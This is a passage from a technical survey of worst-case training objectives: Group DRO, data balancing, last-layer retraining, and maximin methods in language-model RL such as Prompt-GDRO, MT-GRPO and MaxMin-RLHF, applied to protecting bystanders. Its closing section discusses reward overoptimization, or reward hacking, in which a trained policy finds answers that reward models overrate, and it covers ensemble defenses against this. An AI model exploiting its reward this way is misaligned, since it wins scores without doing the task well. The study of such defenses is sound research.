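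Power means replace the exponential with a power, $\big(\frac1K\sum_i H_i^q\big)^{1/q}$. Their relative weights depend on ratios of harms, so the units don't matter, but the harms must be non-negative and have a meaningful zero. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent family for welfare. It divides agent $i$'s contribution to the update by $(\nu + V_i)^\alpha$, where $V_i$ is the agent's expected return and $\nu$ is a small positive constant. The objective approaches maximin as $\alpha$ grows. In two games about shared resources, the method achieved higher total returns and fairer outcomes than the same algorithm trained on total return. Everyone in those games was a learner, so they didn't test effects on bystanders. The method's guarantee of steady improvement relies on penalizing policy changes, and the penalty contains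 the factor $\nu^{-1-\alpha}$. If $\nu = 0.1$, that factor is 100 at $\alpha = 1$ and $10^{11}$ at $\alpha = 10$, so getting close to maximin with this guarantee would require extremely small steps.

Gaussian smoothing adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each harm and averages the maximum over the noise. Each bystander's weight is then the probability that their noisy harm is the largest. An agent that picks the worst-off bystander from one noisy batch and estimates the gradient from another applies this smoothing unintentionally, with a $\sigma$ that depends on the batch size.

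The next table compares these methods in the example where the best possible worst average harm is 0.75.

| Method | Setting | Worst average harm | Keeps the maximin solution in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | $\beta = 10$ | 0.78 | Only as $\beta \to \infty$ |
| Average of the worst $k$ | $k = 2$ | 1.00 | If no supporting weight exceeds $1/k$ |
| Generalised Gini | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.75 | If the rank weights are uneven enough |
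| Power mean | $q = 10$ | 0.77 | Only as $q \to \infty$ |
| Gaussian smoothing | $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.77 | Only as $\sigma \to 0$ |

With only two bystanders, averaging the worst few does badly because $k = 2$ is the same as total harm. It does much better when C is present. With A, B and C at $p = 0.6$, the worst two are C and B, and the gradient is 1.5, compared with 0.13 for log-sum-exp at $\beta = 1$. The agent learns the coin toss however high C's harm is, though a second bystander like C would reduce the gradient to zero. Rank weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a smaller gradient of 0.6 but still work when two bystanders can't be helped. But both methods keep the kink. When A becomes worse off than B, the gradient for the worst two jumps from 1.5 to −1.5, so the agent needs shrinking step sizes or policy averaging to stop the swings.

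## What has Group DRO taught about training on the worst group?

Most of the evidence on worst-case training of neural networks comes from classifiers, not agents. A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group of its data. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, tries to prevent this by training on the group with the highest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on large networks and gave it the algorithm that later papers usually compare against. With $m$ groups, the objective is

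$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. If the groups are bystanders and the loss is harm, this is the worst average harm.

Each of their three datasets contains a misleading clue that usually goes with the right answer.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
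|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither? | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with such a word |

A group is a combination of a label and a clue, so each image dataset has four groups and MultiNLI has six. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on their usual background. A network that uses only the background therefore classifies 95% of the training images correctly but misclassifies every waterbird on land.

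### The algorithm, line by line

Group DRO keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
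4. Move the parameters against the example's gradient, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell$.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.50, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the example drawn has a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to 0.55, and the other's falls to 0.45. If the two groups' average losses stay at 2 and 1, the ratio of their weights grows by about 5% per step and reaches roughly 150 to 1 after 100 steps. Group DRO has no equivalent of ERAM's entropy term, which pulls the weights back towards equality, so a bystander with a high irreducible harm would end up with nearly all the weight.

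An earlier algorithm for the same objective picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, though they give no figures, and it had no convergence guarantee. Group DRO instead changes the group weights gradually, which combines evidence from many batches, so one unlucky batch can't redirect the whole update. This also avoids most of the bias that comes from choosing the worst-off group and estimating its gradient with the same data, because the weights depend mainly on earlier examples when their step size $\eta_q$ is small. The extra training time was under 5%.

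This lesson also applies directly to bystander penalties. ERAM uses the same exponential update, and it outperformed one-hot PPO at the traffic junction, which is better evidence for gradual weights than anything in the original Group DRO experiments. An agent can also improve on line 1 because an episode reveals the harm to every bystander present, so the agent can update all of their weights at once.

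The convergence guarantee is much weaker than the experiments. After $T$ steps the expected error is at most

$$m\,\sqrt{\frac{40\,(R^2G^2 + B^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks, and it covers the average of the parameters over training instead of their final values. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, the bound promises an error of 0.1 only after about 150,000 steps.

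### Perfect in training, poor on the test

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, a language model, with ordinary training and with Group DRO. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst group of the test set.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Usual | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
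| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks trained with and without it both classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training, so both objectives were close to their minimum. But a network can memorise the 1,387 blond men in the training set and still use gender to predict the hair colour of new faces.

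Regularisation is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The strong weight penalty adds a multiple of $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, and the experimenters raised that multiple from 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The network could no longer fit all the training data, so the objective determined which errors it made. On the CelebA training set, ordinary training got only 40.4% of the worst group right, while Group DRO got 93.4% right, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. Group DRO's average test accuracy was only slightly lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8% for ordinary training.

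Early stopping has a similar effect. The image networks trained for one pass through the data instead of 50 or 300, and BERT trained for three instead of 20. A stronger weight penalty did not help BERT, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the network.

The Waterbirds result doesn't quite fit the explanation. With the usual settings, both networks reached 100% accuracy in training, yet the one trained with Group DRO was 17 points more accurate on the worst test group. Networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on new images, and the path training takes apparently affects which network results.

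Some of this may not apply to an agent. In the running example, no policy can lower the harm to both A and B to zero, so the worst-case penalty keeps affecting training even without regularisation. An agent also generates new data as its policy changes, so memorising old episodes helps little if the next ones are different.

The regularisation lesson does apply where the data are limited. A delivery robot that trains on 20 simulated streets with wheelchair users could memorise where to slow down on each of them. Its worst average harm in training would be close to zero, but it might still block the kerb ramp on a new street. The same can happen if the agent learns from a fixed log of past episodes, or if a network trained on a few hundred labelled incidents supplies the harm values. The designer should then measure harm on streets or bystanders that were not in training, and stop training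 early or add a weight penalty if that harm is much higher than in training. If the simulator can produce new streets indefinitely, strong regularisation mostly restricts the policy, and training on more streets is a better remedy.

### Extra weight for small groups

Even with a strong weight penalty, small groups generalise worse. In Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points from training to test for the smallest group and by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

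$$\max_g \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of examples, and $C$ is a constant that the designer tunes. With $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. Training therefore continues to favour the small group until its loss is 0.23 lower. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At $C = 4$ the correction was too strong, and the larger Waterbirds groups suffered.

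The adjustment makes sense for a learned model of harm to bystanders, where $n_g$ would be the number of labelled incidents for each kind of bystander. It is less suitable for harms that the agent measures in its own episodes. The harm estimate for a rarely present bystander is noisy, so it is already the largest of the estimates too often, and the extra term would make this happen more.

### Would fixed weights do?

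A simpler method than Group DRO is to sample all groups equally often and train on the average loss, which effectively gives each group a fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods. Equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

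Fixed weights correct for how rare a group is but not for how hard it is. The same weakness appears in the earlier example with harms of 3 and 1, where both bystanders are present in every episode. Balancing by frequency therefore gives them equal weights, which amounts to penalizing total harm.

In a convex problem, the right fixed weights always exist: Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group solution also minimises some weighted average of the losses. They then give a counterexample for nonconvex losses, with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The best parameter has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average leads to a worst loss of 1. A pair of curves with these properties is

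$$\ell_1(\theta) = \theta\,(1.4 - 0.4\,\theta), \qquad \ell_2(\theta) = \ell_1(1-\theta).$$

| $\theta$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Larger loss | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Since $\ell_1$ rises with $\theta$ and $\ell_2$ falls, the larger loss is lowest where they cross, at 0.5. But both curves bend downwards, so every weighted average of them does too, and is lowest at one end of the range. Minimizing a weighted average therefore never gives 0.5, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the average loss is highest at 0.5.

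Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove that under weak conditions the slope of some weighted average is zero at a worst-group solution. That point can be a maximum of the average, as in the arch example. They also show that algorithms that gradually adjust the weights miss such solutions. In this example, the parameter and the weights spiral away from the solution whatever the step sizes, even if they start very close to it.

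The cruder update, which always follows the larger loss, does better here. It moves towards 0.5 from either side and can settle there if its steps shrink. Log-sum-exp also has a minimum at 0.5 once $\beta$ exceeds 0.8. Gradual weights are usually the better default, but if a run keeps drifting to one extreme, the designer has reason to try these alternatives.

It is unclear how often this happens in large networks. Słowik and Bottou think it is unlikely, because the loss surfaces that other researchers have measured during training are nearly flat except in a few directions, where they bend upwards. If they are right, Group DRO is in practice a way to find good fixed weights.

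An agent can also choose at random, which the classifier in the counterexample can't do. The three rows of the table resemble Spare A, Split and Spare B, and tossing a coin to choose between the first and last rows gives each data point an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than 0.6. The counterexample is therefore a problem for an agent mainly if the designer needs a policy that doesn't randomise.

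### Balancing the data

Group DRO's lead over simpler methods shrank when other researchers tuned those methods more thoroughly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The tests used the three datasets above and CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

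| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO beat ordinary training by 41 points on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds. In this paper's comparison, it won by 7 points on CelebA and 2 on Waterbirds. Most of the original gap on those two datasets therefore came from how well ordinary training had been tuned, not from the objective. But on MultiNLI, Group DRO led by about 10 points in both papers.

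Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 of 4,795 images, yet training on those images gave a slightly better result than Group DRO. Averaged over the datasets, this method also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

Discarding data to balance the groups works without much regularisation, unlike reweighting. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for discarding, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. The theory of linear classifiers suggests why. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the closest points. Reweighting the points doesn't move this boundary, but removing some of them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022)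 proves that, for these widest-margin classifiers, discarding data to balance the groups can lower the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI was different because its misleading clue is too weak. Only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards a lot of useful data to remove a minor problem. Group DRO can instead use the losses to set how much it corrects for the clue.

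When some bystanders are rare, a designer should therefore try balancing first, for example by making wheelchair users appear more often in the simulator. If the worst average harm is still high, rarity was not the cause, and learned weights are worth their extra complexity. Balancing does not help when two bystanders appear equally often and the agent has to choose between them, as in the running example.

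### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the right features but weight them badly. When they removed the backgrounds from the test images, the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94% on these images, compared with 38.4% on the normal test.

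Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer, which turns features into an answer. A small held-out set with equal numbers from each group is enough to train the new layer, and only that set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These figures are within 1.5 points of published Group DRO results on every dataset except MultiNLI, where Deep Feature Reweighting was 3 points behind.

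The gain from last-layer retraining seems to come from the balanced data, not the two-stage procedure. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages. Retraining brought large gains over ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original one. They found no strong evidence that features collapse to a single point per class within normal training times, which they had first suspected as the cause. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on realistic medical data and concluded that retrained networks remain susceptible to misleading clues.

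An agent could use the same method by learning its task first and then retraining the last layer of its policy with a worst-case harm penalty. With fixed features the remaining problem is small, so trying many penalty settings would take little compute. But a bird classifier's labels require it to learn what birds look like, while training only on delivery speed doesn't require an agent to distinguish a wheelchair from a parked bicycle. If the agent's features don't separate the two, a new last layer can't either. Including a harm penalty in the reward from the start, even one based on total harm, would help the agent learn the difference.

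### Fewer samples

The original convergence bound implies that Group DRO with $m$ groups needs about $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced this to $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, close to the proven minimum of $m/\varepsilon^2$. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 multiplies the older requirement by 30,000 and the newer one by 300.

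The original algorithm wastes samples because it picks groups uniformly at random and then scales each gradient by the group's weight, so most draws barely change the parameters and a few change them a lot. Zhang and colleagues give two remedies. One draws an example from every group at each step. The other draws a single example per step and updates the weights with a method from bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the outcome of the option it tried.

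A classifier needs a separate example from each group, but an agent gets data on every bystander from a single episode if all bystanders are present in every episode. In this theory, the number of episodes needed then grows only with $\log m$. The bandit version suits a simulator that can place only one bystander in each episode. Both results assume convex losses, so for a neural policy they are only a guide to which sampling scheme wastes less data.

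Zhang and colleagues also consider groups with very different amounts of data. Suppose a designer has 10,000 episodes with an ordinary pedestrian and 100 with a wheelchair user. If the agent updates after every pedestrian episode and includes the wheelchair user whenever one appears, the error bound for the wheelchair user is about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, which guarantees nothing when losses lie between 0 and 1. If the agent instead makes only 100 updates, each using 100 pedestrian episodes and one wheelchair episode, the bound is about 0.11 for the wheelchair user and 0.02 for the pedestrian. Learning from the wheelchair user's episodes alone would give a bound of 0.1. So it can be better to wait until every bystander has appeared before updating, at least if the designer can keep the policy fixed in the meantime.

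Other work improves the rates under additional conditions. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) reduces the growth in computation from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$, but only for a fixed dataset that the algorithm can revisit. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gets below the usual lower bound when the groups satisfy a sparsity condition. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) extends convergence theory to some nonconvex problems, with Group DRO as an application, which is closer to what a neural policy would need.

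### When the groups are unknown or wrong

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, but it tolerates some error in those labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9% with these labels, 86.7% with the correct labels, and 37.8% with ordinary training.

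Group labels are harder to do without when choosing the final model. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by average validation accuracy, without group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. Group DRO lost 15 points, more than its whole advantage over ordinary training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares, including those that train without group labels, still use group information to select the final model. For an agent, the equivalent is to choose between saved policies by their worst average harm on fresh episodes, which a simulator makes fairly easy.

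Training on the worst group is much harder with little data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods on image datasets, most of which they cut down to 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation images. They applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the misleading clue, which is a harder test than using it from the start. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over nine test cases, was 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after Group DRO. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation had the highest average, at 63%. It alters images so that the network's answer changes, then adds the altered images to the training set.

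Group DRO's results vary widely around their average. On photographs of smiling faces with a misleading watermark, Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct group labels with labels from an automatic tool, accuracy rose to 40.8%, although only 20% of the tool's labels were right for one of the small groups. The bad labels are unlikely to have caused the improvement. A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of final model was largely luck. On microscope images of tissue, switching to automatic labels cut worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%.

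*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that several misleading clues make the problem worse, because each additional clue splits the groups into smaller ones. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. The same problem arises if the designer groups bystanders by age, mobility, eyesight and so on.

Group DRO is still used where the groups are obvious. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, which the records show directly. Individual bystanders are as easy to identify in a simulator, but harder on a real pavement. A worst-case penalty also can't protect a kind of bystander the designer never listed. Słowik and Bottou recommend first releasing a system experimentally, examining the cases where it does worst, and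 retraining if they reveal a missing group. For a delivery robot, that would mean looking through its worst incidents for a pattern, such as several involving people with white canes.

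## How do worst-case objectives fare in reinforcement learning of language models?

The largest tests so far of worst-case objectives under policy gradients are recent experiments on language models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, and either an automatic check or a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, scores them. A policy gradient method such as PPO or GRPO then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

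The experiments take the worst case over different things, and they also place the minimum differently.

| Worst case over | Where the minimum goes |
|---|---|
| Groups of prompts | Over average results |
| Groups of people | Over average results |
| Reward models | Inside each answer's reward |
| Steps of reasoning | Inside each answer's reward |

### Groups of prompts

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems and sorted the problems into ten bins by how well the model was doing on them. They measured this by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, averaged over recent attempts at each problem. Bin 0 held problems with an average below 10%, and bin 9 held those at 90% or more. A problem changed bins only when its average crossed a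 boundary by a set margin, so that noise would not keep moving problems between bins and changing their weights.

Each bin $b$ has a score $S_b$, a running average of the training loss $\bar\ell_b$ on its problems. The method, called Prompt-GDRO, turns the score into a weight:

$$S_b \leftarrow 0.88\,S_b + 0.12\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = e^{0.65\,S_b}.$$

It then multiplies each problem's update by its bin's weight, up to a cap of 15. Panaganti and colleagues show that if the scores equalled the bins' true average losses, these updates would follow the gradient of log-sum-exp with an inverse temperature of 0.65. With ten bins, the error bound $\log K/\beta$ is then 3.5. Since rewards in these experiments are either −1 or 1, two bins' average rewards can differ by at most 2, so the bound doesn't guarantee any focus on the worst bin.

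The next table gives pass@8 on reasoning benchmarks for the best checkpoint of each run. The last column is for Rollout-GDRO, a second method from the same paper. It leaves the weights alone and varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, with an average of 4.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 9.74% | 56.14 |
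| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 13.13% | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 8.96% | 67.75 |

Prompt-GDRO improved overall performance by 5 to 7 percentage points. Panaganti and colleagues measured the worst group's accuracy only in a small study on the MATH benchmark, where it was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of Group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO's running averages kept about 24 in use.

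### Why the weight avoided the hardest problems

A worst-case objective should put most of its weight on bin 0, but late in training Prompt-GDRO put most of it on bins 6 to 8. (The paper sometimes calls these bins hard, although by its own definition higher bins are easier.) The likely reason is that the loss doesn't measure failure. GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_j$ with the other attempts at the same problem:

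$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If one attempt in four is right, its value is 1.73 and the others are −0.58 each. If three are right, their values are 0.58 each and the wrong one is −1.73. The values add up to zero in both cases, and if all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every value is zero. Just before an update, the loss is minus the average of these values, so apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model, it is zero however often the model fails. The loss moves away from zero only as the policy changes between collecting the attempts and finishing the update.

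Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that a task the model always fails can have the same GRPO loss as one it always solves, so the loss can't show which task needs more weight.

The hardest bin also produces little training signal. The table shows what the bins imply if each attempt at a problem has the same independent chance of success.

| Bin | Success rate per attempt | Chance that four attempts differ |
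|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.3% | At most 5% |
| 6 to 8 | 11% to 25% | 37% to 68% |
| 9 | Above 25% | Up to 88%, but 0 if the model never fails |

Four identical results give no gradient, so extra weight on bin 0 would mostly have had no effect. In bins 6 to 8 the model still fails most attempts, but it succeeds often enough to learn. Prompt-GDRO therefore ended up close to the learnability rule, which chooses problems that the model sometimes solves. Rollout-GDRO's similar gains also suggest that a better training signal mattered more than protecting the worst group.

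A correction for rare bins may have contributed. Panaganti and colleagues divide each bin's loss by its share of the batch, so a positive loss counts 25 times as much in a bin with 2% of the problems as in one with half of them. Early in training, most of the smallest model's problems are in bin 0, so the higher bins are the rare ones. The largest model later solves most problems, and its weights are then distributed slightly more towards the lower bins than its problems are, as this explanation would predict.

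Even a score that measured failure would not have fixed the objective. Bin 0 contains only problems with a pass@8 below 10%, so any problem that improves enough leaves the bin. Training can empty the bin, but any problems left in it will, by definition, still have a high failure rate.

### Tasks instead of difficulty bins

Ramesh and colleagues avoid both problems by grouping prompts by task and setting the weights from each task's average reward. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks: reaching a target number by arithmetic, solving logic puzzles, and inferring a rule from examples (ARC). With a strict worst-task objective, the weights swung as described earlier, soon collapsing onto the worst task and then jumping whenever another became worse. The arithmetic task received almost no weight after the first steps.

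Their method, MT-GRPO, damps the swings by giving each task $k$ the score

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the task's average reward and $I_k$ is how much the last update improved its GRPO objective. Tasks with low scores gain weight. A task that is weak but improving therefore gains less than one that is weak and stuck, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the objective closer to the strict worst case.

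With the learned weights alone, ARC had an average weight of 0.80 but made up only 45% of the problems that affected the update, because many ARC problems gave no gradient. MT-GRPO therefore keeps sampling until each task has its intended share of problems with a nonzero gradient. The table separates the weighting from the sampling and includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces zero-gradient problems but does not control the tasks' shares.

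| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with learned weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal weights with controlled shares | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% on the worst task. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from recovering the missing signal, which DAPO does without any worst-case objective. Learned weights added about 4 points once the shares were right. In a later test with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and ARC, worst-task accuracy was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with MT-GRPO.

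MT-GRPO would handle irreducible harm badly. A bystander like C, whose harm never changes, would have a low reward that never improved, so the rule would keep moving weight to C while the other bystanders' rewards were still improving.

### Groups of people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people want different things from a language model. The method sorts users into groups and trains a reward model for each. In every round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs PPO for that group alone, a one-hot update.

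They compared this with a single reward model for everyone, trained on data with group ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the answers. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model to the original one, for three pairs of groups.

| Pair | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
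| Second | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's figure by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 model, but by only 8, 2 and 3 points over the 1:1 model. The 1:1 model is the fairer comparison because the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF also came from an even mix of users. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Both groups did better in all three pairs, so their wishes apparently conflicted little and a one-hot update had few chances to cause swings.

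Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority group poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data. Their alternative keeps the maximin objective but trains one layer of the reward model on all groups' data and adds a small separate part for each group. The next table gives the minority's average score on two tasks. The last row shows a maximin policy trained on the true scores instead of learned ones.

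| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | | 0.415 | |

The policy trained on true scores did best on both tasks, so inaccurate reward models caused much of the shortfall. Sharing data helped the smallest minorities, which supports using one value network for all bystanders when some are rare. But on the maths task, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. The majority on that task wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed ones, so the shared layer may have obscured this difference.

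Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how much extra data a learner needs to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$, a difference in entropy, measures how clearly that group differs from the next. Halving $\Delta$ therefore multiplies the extra data needed by 16.

Another approach removes the reinforcement learning. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains directly on a fixed set of answer pairs, in which people have marked the one they prefer, and minimises the loss of the worst group. This is much closer to Group DRO on classifiers, because the data don't change with the policy. The paper warns that average performance can suffer and offers a mixture of the two objectives:

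$$(1-\chi)\,(\text{average loss}) + \chi\,(\text{worst group's loss}).$$

Apart from an overall scale factor, this is the same as adding a little average harm with $\mu = (1-\chi)/\chi$, so $\chi = 0.9$ gives $\mu = 0.11$. *MPO* (2025), which also aims to serve people with different preferences, describes MaxMin-RLHF as resource-intensive and prone to unstable training when objectives compete.

### Several reward models for one answer

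A reward model only estimates how good an answer is, and long training against it tends to find answers that it overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and giving each answer the lowest of their scores. An answer then gets too high a score only if every model overrates it, whereas one faulty model can be enough to inflate an average.

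The lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low, just as the largest of several noisy harm estimates is usually too high. For five models with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest score is too low by $1.16\sigma$ on average. This bias is a fault when an agent is trying to identify the worst-off bystander, but it is useful in an ensemble because it lowers the scores of answers on which the models disagree.

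The protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall drops to $0.37\sigma$, and an answer that all of them overrate looks safe. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced this kind of over-optimisation, particularly with noisy labels. In a 2022 study, Gleave and Irving found that the models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. They thought this was partly because the models all came from one language model and were therefore very similar. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation ensembles need by having the reward models share a network and differ only in their final layers, which probably makes their errors even more alike.

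Taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models causes few training difficulties here. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this minimum as a comparison method. The answer is scored only at its final token, so PPO receives one number per answer, as it would from a single reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also defines a reward as the minimum over an ensemble, then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

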